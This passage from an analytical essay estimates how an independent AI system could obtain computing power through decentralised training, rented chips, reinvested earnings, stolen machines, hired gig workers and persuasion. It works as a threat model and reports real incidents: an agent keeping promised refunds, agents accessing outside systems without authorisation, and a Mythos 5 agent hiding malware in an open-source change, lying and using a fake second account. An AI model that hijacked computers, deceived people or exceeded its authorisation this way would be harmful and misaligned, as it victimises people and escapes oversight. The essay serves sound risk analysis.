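Because strangers were taking part, the developers had to guard against useless or harmful updates. Their checking program measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after each update. It penalised any participant whose update helped more on random text than on the text they had been assigned, since this suggested copying. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the program accepted 17.

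Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023 on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. So a few dozen clusters, connected over the internet, produced a model about as good as a leading open-weight model from three years earlier. Other runs have done worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU after training on 1.2 trillion tokens, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

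Covenant's reported efficiency is harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues state that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. That would keep the chips busy 94.5% of the time. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and in a round with 20 participants each one downloads 19 updates, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Either the connections were several times faster than stated, or the 70 seconds don't include part of the transfer. With ten minutes of downloading and over two of uploading, the chips would be busy only about 62% of the time, which is still usable.

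The participants also all depended on the blockchain network Bittensor to coordinate them. BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the run, has left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of holding far more control than the public believed. The accusations are unconfirmed.

### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every cluster, which excludes almost all home hardware. The alternative is to put a few layers on each machine during training, as Petals does when running a model. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the computation, so communication becomes less of a problem as models grow.

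It is still a serious problem at 8 billion parameters. In the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, each boundary between machines has to pass on 5,120 numbers for every token, in sequences of 4,096 tokens:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

At 200 megabits per second that takes over three seconds, and the machines must repeat it for every sequence, in both directions. The team, from the company Pluralis Research, redesigned the model so that the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers for each token exactly from about 51. The transfer then takes about 0.03 seconds. The redesign limits what the model's layers can compute. The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

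The model had seven stages, and several machines held copies of each. Nobody outside Pluralis ever held the full model. A separate program sent each sequence through one machine per stage, avoiding slow or missing machines. The copies of a stage trained independently, but every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, covering all of them every 400 steps.

The public run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens. It used 330 contributed machines, about 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training error stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run. Per unit of peak computing power, the network processed tokens 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s.

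This is the strongest evidence so far that people can train a useful-sized model on consumer graphics cards, but the machines were not typical home computers. More than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, the two most powerful gaming cards of recent years, and most of the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while gaming computers usually have 16 to 64, so many contributors were probably running servers. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the network's computing power, and four machines in each of the other five stages.

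The whole network was also small. Its peak speed at 16 bits was about 40,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to 40 H100s. Because the network was 63% efficient, about 25 H100s in one room could have done the same work.

The run stayed small despite having many volunteers. People at 612 internet addresses tried to join, but two-thirds never got in, mostly because the run was full. The developers also chose not to add machines to the last stage, although it was holding up the others, because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed the model's learning. Adding machines therefore doesn't always speed up a run proportionally.

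### Reinforcement learning

Many recent models go through reinforcement learning after their initial training. In a common version, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, which usually takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters.

This work is much easier to spread across scattered computers. Each machine makes its attempts with its own copy of the model and sends back only text. The copies can be out of date, typically by two to five versions, so the machines can keep working while a new version downloads. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a machine with Pluralis's median download speed could download it in about six minutes.

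Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and over 800 nodes, making it the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run that Epoch AI had found by December 2025. The trainer discarded any problem on which all attempts scored the same, since such attempts don't show which approach is better. This raised inference's share of the computing further, and the scattered machines ended up using four times as much computing power as the machines adjusting the parameters.

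This may be the most useful form of scattered training for a newcomer. The newcomer could download an open-weight model, which someone else has paid to train, and improve it on problems whose answers a program can check. But it would still need a well-connected cluster to adjust the model's parameters. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so even a company that specialises in decentralised training did not always choose it.

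### How far behind the largest models?

Each run's total computation is a rough estimate that assumes six operations per parameter per training token. The figure for Pluralis-8B is the developers' own measurement.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | – |
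| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 participants, at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 contributed machines plus Pluralis's own |

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training was technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that the developers pursuing it were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

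Some evidence suggests that training large models on scattered computers is technically feasible. Epoch estimated that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model 8 times larger over the same connections by using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them. Because a larger model also needs more text, this would allow about 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data during training might raise that to 256 times. That would still not have closed the gap, and some of these methods may interfere with each other. But Covenant-72B, which is 7.2 times the size of INTELLECT-1, has since worked, confirming that the first step, the increase in model size, is possible.

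The computing power used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while that used in the largest training runs overall had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch calculated that it would close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch doubted that the trend could last that long. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and one with AI equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ in a run. Epoch estimated from these cases that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times, which it thought would sustain the current pace for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, that growth would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years, which strengthens Epoch's conclusion. The largest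 runs are also still growing. If they stood at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in late 2025, fivefold annual growth would take them past 3 × 10²⁷ in just over a year.

The runs of 2026 show no sign of faster progress. Staying on the 20-fold trend would require completing a run of around 10²⁵ operations by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used about 20 times fewer operations than that, and Pluralis-8B about 300 times fewer. Two runs are weak evidence, and a larger one may exist.

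Several companies have made bigger claims. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, with China Mobile as a partner, and has begun retraining it in public. The parameter count doesn't show how much training the model received, so it is hard to compare with Covenant-72B. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a promotional release, mentions an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090 cards, which the team Chutes announced in September 2026 and said had cost $6,500. That may well be cheap, but the run was also very small. If a card rents for 50 cents an hour, $6,500 buys 13,000 hours of card time, or perhaps a tenth of the computation in the Pluralis run.

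*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, makes the opposite case to Epoch's. It compares decentralised training to the personal computer, which displaced the mainframe although it looked marginal at first. It also argues that contributors have already paid for their devices and have no cooling costs. A volunteer with an idle card does only have to pay for electricity, but a home card uses several times as much of it for the same computation. The article also describes the Pluralis run as using "thousands" of graphics cards, when about 60 contributed machines were active at a time. Personal computers won because millions of people bought them to use separately, whereas training one model requires the machines to work together, which is where most of the losses arise.

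### Large projects can use the same methods

Much of the research on low-communication training comes from Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. In April 2026 DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets the clusters train without waiting for each other. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever clusters are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the updated version. If a cluster fails, the others continue, and it catches up later.

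Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight independent clusters, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58%, even with software that let it continue on the remaining chips. In another test, the team added clusters for part of the run, as if borrowing chips that were idle at night. Quadrupling the number of clusters this way cut training time by 38% for the same total computation, with no loss in benchmark scores.

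*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Google can also combine different generations of its chips in one run, so older hardware stays useful for longer.

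A newcomer would find these conditions hard to match. Even 0.84 gigabits per second is 14 times a typical home upload speed. Google's clusters each hold a full copy of the model and can use each other's results without checking them, and there are few enough clusters that differences between the copies do little harm. If the loss does grow by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in clusters, a large project that joins eight data centres would need at most 1.5 times as much computation as it would in a single one. A newcomer that joins 10,000 home computers would need six times as much, and its machines would be slower, less reliable and harder to check. Low-communication training lets a newcomer attempt runs that were impossible over the internet before 2023, but it probably adds more computing power to large projects than to newcomers.

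## How could a newcomer pay for computing power, or take it?

### What an hour of computing costs

The simplest way for a newcomer to get more computing power is to rent it. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price of an H100 GPU in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour on demand (with no commitment) and $3.26 for customers who reserved one for a fixed term. Many customers seem to pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price in a separate sample was $3.53. The two samples cover different sellers, so the gap isn't purely a discount.

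A year has 8,760 hours, which gives these yearly costs:

| Chips | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | $2.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 10,000 H100e | $240 million | $343 million |
| 1 million H100e | $24 billion | $34 billion |

The last row is hypothetical, because nobody has a million spare H100s to rent out, and trying to rent that many would drive up the price. But a few companies spend on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

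Some hardware is cheaper. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card, rents for a median of $0.48 an hour and has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so it costs roughly $1.45 per H100e-hour. With only 24 gigabytes of memory, it suits a newcomer that wants to run many copies of a small model. "Spot" chips, which the provider can take back at any time, cost a little over half the on-demand price.

Owning chips is cheaper still for anyone who can afford a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that one with a capacity of a gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power it would hold about 0.9 million H100e. If everything lasts five years:

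($38 billion ÷ 5 + $0.9 billion) ÷ (0.9 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.08 per H100e-hour

This leaves out interest, which might add another 20 or 30 cents. Google owns most of its chips, so it probably pays about half what a renter pays, or less.

### Competing with the large buyers

The price of renting computing power rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

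SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes how the shortage affected smaller customers. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand chips of every type had sold out, and when the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find chips to rent and sells data on their prices, so it benefits from talk of a shortage, but other data also show rents rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

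Small orders were easier to fill by November, when Sarı found that 30% of H100 listings were confirmed as available. A newcomer can probably get eight chips, which would cost about $750 a day at $3.92 an hour each.

Larger orders usually require a contract. According to SemiAnalysis, the big developers rent whole clusters for four or five years and renew their old H100 contracts, so those chips never return to the market. Smaller developers have also started signing for more than four years, paying over 20% of the price in advance. A four-year contract for 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each would cost $82 million, with more than $16 million due in advance. An AI system with no backers, assets or legal identity would find it very hard to sign such a contract.

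Long contracts also protect the large developers from price rises. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports. A newcomer renting by the hour would have paid the higher price from that day, while a developer with a five-year contract would have kept its old price until the contract ended. Futures, contracts that fix a price in advance, might eventually give small customers similar protection. *Compute Crunch?*, in the newsletter Newcomer, reports that two exchanges plan to offer computing-power futures but were still waiting for regulators' approval.

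### Growing by reinvestment

Suppose a newcomer rents chips, sells the work they do, and spends everything it earns on more chips. It pays *c* dollars in rent per chip-hour and earns *r* dollars, averaged over all the hours it pays for, including idle ones. Each time its customers pay, its cash has changed by a simple factor:

new cash = old cash × *r* ÷ *c*

If *r* is greater than *c*, the newcomer grows. Starting with 8 H100e at $3 an hour takes about $17,500 for the first month. If customers pay once a month, growth looks like this:

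| Earnings per chip-hour | Growth per month | Growth per year | Time to reach 1.74 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | none | none | never |
| $3.30 | 10% | 3.1-fold | 10.7 years |
| $4.50 | 50% | 130-fold | 2.5 years |
| $6.00 | 100% | 4,096-fold | 1.5 years |

The last column uses OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 as a fixed target. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was growing about fourfold a year, which is 12% a month. A newcomer with a 10% monthly surplus would fall further behind every year. To keep pace, it would have to earn at least $3.37 for every $3 of rent.

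The growth rate depends just as much on how quickly customers pay. With the same 10% surplus and weekly payments, the newcomer would grow 142-fold in a year instead of threefold. Small jobs that customers pay for at once are therefore much more attractive than large projects invoiced at the end.

The table assumes that the newcomer can always find customers and chips at the same prices. To keep 1.74 million H100e in use at $3.30 an hour each, it would have to sell $50 billion of work a year, which is on the scale of the largest AI developers' revenue. Other sellers would notice the profits and enter the market long before then.

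If each of the newcomer's chips generates 10 million tokens an hour and customers pay $0.60 per million, each chip earns $6 an hour, enough for the newcomer to double in size every month. But competitors can download the same open-weight model, rent the same chips, and win customers by charging $0.50, then $0.40. The newcomer's surplus over its costs falls to 10% at $0.33 and to zero at $0.30.

Prices near that level are realistic. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy, and twice that if they are busy half the time. The supply of AI labour is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the AI memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

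Rising chip rents can also wipe out the newcomer's surplus. SemiAnalysis says that AI tools return five to ten times their cost to the people who use them, and concludes that rents could rise a long way before demand weakens. If a rented chip reliably earned $6 an hour, other firms would bid for it, and the cloud company would soon charge more than $3. A newcomer that earned $4.20 per chip-hour made 35 cents an hour when the rent was $3.85, but lost 30 cents an hour after Nebius raised its price.

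A cloud company that owns its chips, at a cost of $1.08 an hour each, could in principle sell the same tokens for about $0.11 per million. It has little reason to do so while others will pay $3 an hour to rent each chip. Competition will therefore probably push token prices close to the renters' costs and leave most of the profit to the chips' owners. A newcomer can keep a surplus only if it earns more from a chip than anyone else can, for example because it has a better model or customers nobody else serves.

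Some evidence suggests that a better model is worth a lot. SemiAnalysis reports paying around $5 per million tokens for its own AI use, at least 14 times Ornn's cost for running an open model. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis's tokens probably include text the model read as well as text it wrote. Ornn finds a narrower gap per completed task, with the cheapest comparable open-weight model costing about a fifth as much as a closed one.

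Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that large developers are planning data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn. They raise the difference from investors, lenders and business partners. A newcomer with human backers can do the same on a smaller scale. For example, $20 million from one investor would rent about 800 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each. An AI system without backers can only reinvest what it earns, so its ability to earn money matters much more.

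### AI agents in business

The company Andon Labs has tested this since early 2025, first in a simulation and then with real shops. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models tested, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But in its worst run it ended with less than it started with. Agents typically failed because they assumed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and they never recovered from the confusion. One agent decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

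Later models did better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a second version of the test, which covers a simulated year. Andon estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds and then kept the money. This worked in the simulation, but a real business that did it would probably lose its payment account.

Real customers were harder to deal with. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop's balance fell from $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

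In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, the agent rarely had a losing week once it had newer models, better records and a rule that it must check its costs before quoting a price. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* described a similar machine in its own newsroom, where journalists persuaded the agent to give its stock away and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. The results don't conflict, because the journalists were trying to break it. An independent newcomer would meet both ordinary customers and people trying to exploit it.

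In a much more ambitious trial in 2026, Andon gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Ryan reports in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that the shop had a three-year lease and that Luna had a company credit card, a phone number and internet access. Luna chose the concept and the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells games, tote bags and books about AI. Luna's most visible mistake was ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

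The shop's early revenue was only $2,000, according to the Retail Owners Institute. Even if all of it had been profit, it would have been enough to rent one H100 for three weeks. Andon's co-founder Axel Backlund said Luna could do each task of running a shop but might lack "a strategic element". The shop had only just opened, and many human owners also lose money at first, so its early revenue is weak evidence of how Luna would do over three years.

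Andon has since also opened cafés. In June, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents now run whole businesses with no human making the decisions, and that they have passed government labour inspections. He doubted that humans could do much better. These are a company's claims about its own product, and passing inspections doesn't show that a café makes money.

Shops may also be a poor test of what a newcomer could earn, because a second copy of Luna wouldn't bring more customers through the door. A newcomer would do better to sell work over the internet, such as programming or translation, where a thousand copies can serve a thousand customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI services, so plenty of people will pay for AI labour. But those companies have salespeople, lawyers and reputations, and their customers usually check the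 work. None of Andon's trials shows an agent finding such customers by itself and earning more than the rent on its chips.

### Stolen computers

A newcomer that can't pay for computers might take them instead. In an older forum debate, a sceptic listed several things that would all have to be true before this could help an AI system much. The system would have to be able to split its work among the stolen machines. There would have to be enough of them to justify the risk of discovery, and enough that the system could use only a fraction of their capacity and avoid slowing them down noticeably. What it gained would also have to let it take over still more machines, without diminishing returns. The sceptic argued that a long list of conditions is less likely to hold than it sounds. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time.

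His opponent replied that individual criminals had built large networks of stolen computers, and that one such network was already mining Bitcoin. This is a good answer to the claim that theft is impossible, but a weaker one on whether theft would be enough, because Bitcoin mining needs almost no communication between machines and loses nothing when one disappears. The sceptic's conditions also aren't independent, since an AI system skilled enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others.

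We can estimate what stolen home computers would be worth. Take 100,000 gaming computers, each with a card worth 0.05 H100e and switched on for four hours a day:

100,000 × 0.05 × 4/24 ≈ 830 H100e on average

At the RTX 4090's rental price of $1.45 per H100e-hour, that computing power is worth almost $11 million a year. This would be a very large gain for a system with no money, but AI start-ups regularly raise as much from investors legally. The computing power is also only about one two-thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

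A collection of hijacked computers shrinks constantly as owners replace or repair them. If a newcomer gains 10,000 machines a week and loses a fifth of what it holds each week, it levels off at 50,000, where losses equal gains. If owners and security companies remove it twice as fast, the limit falls to 25,000.

Some criminal networks of hijacked computers have survived for years, including 911 S5, which the US authorities dismantled in 2024. But 911 S5 mainly used the computers to relay other people's internet traffic, which takes little processing power. AI work would keep a computer's graphics card at full load, which the owner is far more likely to notice.

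Data-centre chips are far more useful, and their owners watch them more closely. A thousand H100s rent for about $2,740 an hour, and in a tight market a paying customer is usually waiting for them. If the newcomer stole the use of a thousand and the owner took ten days to notice and stop it, the newcomer would get 240,000 chip-hours, worth about $660,000. That would be enough to run many copies of a finished model, but far too little to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens.

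OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing in 2026 reached the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. Both companies then paused some of their training or testing, and a US senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

A newcomer that steals computing power also risks losing what it has obtained honestly. Cloud companies and banks can close its accounts, and its backers may face prosecution. A newcomer with 5,000 rented H100s would risk all of them to gain the equivalent of 830 more from those 100,000 gaming computers, so theft makes most sense for a system that has almost nothing to lose.

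## What could people reached online add?

A newcomer made only of software can write code, answer emails and send money from a crypto wallet, but it can't plug in a server or look inside a warehouse. Banks have to identify the person behind an account, and software can't sign a binding contract in its own name. People also know things that nobody has put online, such as which local electrician turns up on time, and some work inside organisations that outsiders can't enter.

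One person can fix the legal problem by registering a company and opening its bank account. The newcomer can then rent chips, invoice customers and employ staff through that company. Andon's shop agent Luna could hire people because Andon had arranged the lease and the credit card. But whoever signs for the company also controls it, and if the director empties the account, the newcomer can't sue. The newcomer could keep most of its money in a crypto wallet and send the company only each month's rent, though it would still need the director's signature for everything important.

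Physical work takes many people, in many places, and for that the newcomer would have to hire.

### How many people are for hire

In 2023 the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* estimated that there were 154 to 435 million online gig workers, people who find paid tasks through websites and apps. That is 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The lower figure is an estimate of registered workers, based on the platforms' websites and traffic, and excludes China. The higher figure comes from a survey in 17 countries. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) questioned the higher figure. From the same survey, the World Bank found 132.5 million "main" gig workers, who worked at least ten hours a week and earned a substantial part of their income this way.

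Many people who register for online work do little of it. An earlier estimate for 2013, which the World Bank cites, gave 48 million workers and $2 billion in revenue. That is about $42 per worker for the year, so most of the 48 million can have done very little.

People are also expensive compared with chips. At $10 an hour, a thousand full-time workers would cost $20 million a year, as much as renting about 800 H100s. A newcomer would therefore hire people mainly for work its software can't do.

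### Services through which AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post tasks and pay through software. Agents at first paid in cryptocurrency, so they needed no bank account. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that one of the first offers was $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it.

RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents within days of its launch, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By December it was advertising over 787,000 profiles.

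The site had far less work than workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 workers. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The paper describes 295 listings as at least partly filled, although its status counts allow 85 at most. The 295 are more likely to be places for individual workers. If so, requesters had filled about 2.4% of the 12,049 places offered, for which people had sent almost 51,000 applications. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and submitted a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

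It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. About a third of the February listings came through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May and found only 72 (9%), from 20 display names, that were labeled as requested by an agent or bot. The drop from a third to 9% probably means little, because the first figure counts posting channels and the second counts labels. In February, nearly all the listings posted through software channels were labeled "human", so the labels may miss many agents.

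Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings. Of two competing services, one had a single listing and the other had none.

The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (*Hire a human*, 2026). The article describes two completed jobs. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site had made the offer.

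Plenty of people seem willing to work for an AI system. In February the median offer was $25 per worker, and the typical listing drew 29 applicants. A new AI system could probably find someone within days to photograph a building or collect a parcel. The service lacked agents with money and useful work to offer. None of these studies found an agent using hired workers to build or run anything substantial.

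Some of the listings involved getting around identity checks. Mehta and Deshkumar counted eight for fraudulent accounts or credentials, at a median of $13, and four that asked a worker to stand in for someone else, at about $60 an hour. These would help a new AI system sign up for websites, but they are a poor basis for a business because a bank that discovers a false account holder will freeze the money.

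### Checking the work, and waiting for it

An employer that can't visit the site has to rely on what workers send back. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photographs, 31% for proof of identity and 27% for video. About a fifth required repeated checks. Software can read a thousand reports at once, so supervision needn't cost much. But workers can fake photographs, and AI has made this easier.

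One remedy is to pay several people for the same job. Suppose 90% of workers report honestly whether a warehouse is empty. If the newcomer asks three of them separately and goes with the majority, it gets the right answer 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Giving the same task to three people triples the cost and works only for tasks that several people can repeat, which rules out jobs like installing a particular server. For skilled work, the new AI system would have to find, test and keep people it had reason to trust.

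Human speed sets another limit. Suppose a project would take an ordinary company 100 days, 20 of them for physical work and 80 for planning, design and paperwork. A system that does the 80 days of office work a hundred times faster finishes in:

20 + 80 ÷ 100 = 20.8 days

That is nearly five times faster overall, but even infinitely fast software could not cut the total below 20 days. More workers help if they can divide the job, as with photographing a thousand shops, but hardly help if they have to wait for concrete to set. Large projects face the same limit, though they start with experienced crews.

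### Can an AI talk people into helping?

Besides hiring people, a newcomer might persuade them to donate money, lend it their names or let it into their computers.

The best experiments so far come from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

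The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Average shifts in agreement, compared with the control group, were:

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
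| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

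In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers, from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity, gave 6.6 pence more, so the AI was more than three times as effective. At that rate, a million conversations would bring in an extra £213,000, but only if a million people agreed to chat about a charity for ten minutes. The researchers paid participants to do this and provided the money they donated.

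The effects mostly wore off. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect when people were given a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. A new AI system that wanted lasting supporters would have to keep talking to them.

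Computing power would hardly limit how many people the AI could talk to. Six replies of 294 words are about 2,400 tokens, so a chip that generates 10 million tokens an hour could write the replies for roughly 4,000 conversations each hour. Finding 4,000 people willing to talk would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that an AI may do worse against someone the audience already knows and trusts.

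Large projects can also use this ability. All the models in the experiments came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A newcomer with an equally persuasive model might beat a human fundraiser, but it would have no advantage over those four companies.

### A maintainer who refused

In a case from July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade people who had something to lose. AISI was testing whether several models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

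According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent in the most serious run wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a small open-source program. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, and its maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change that contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent edited the code to look harmless and argued with him, then created a second account, from which it claimed to have reviewed the change and found it useful. It also emailed malicious files to the maintainer and another developer.

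Demir began to doubt his own judgement. But he ran the code on an isolated system, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change. In a Reuters interview that NDTV carried as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, Demir recalled that the obvious lies had made him take the agent for a person.

The agent had no limit on how much it could write, but it failed because Demir could test its claims. Participants in the Oxford and AISI experiments had no comparable way to test a claim about British policy, and little reason to try. Demir could also consult his own AI model, as most programmers now can.

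This is a single attempt, and AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The agent also may not have understood that it was dealing with real people. A newcomer could approach many maintainers. If each independently had a 2% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one in a hundred would be 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because GitHub, which hosts the code, suspends fake accounts and developers warn each other.

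### Cortés and his allies

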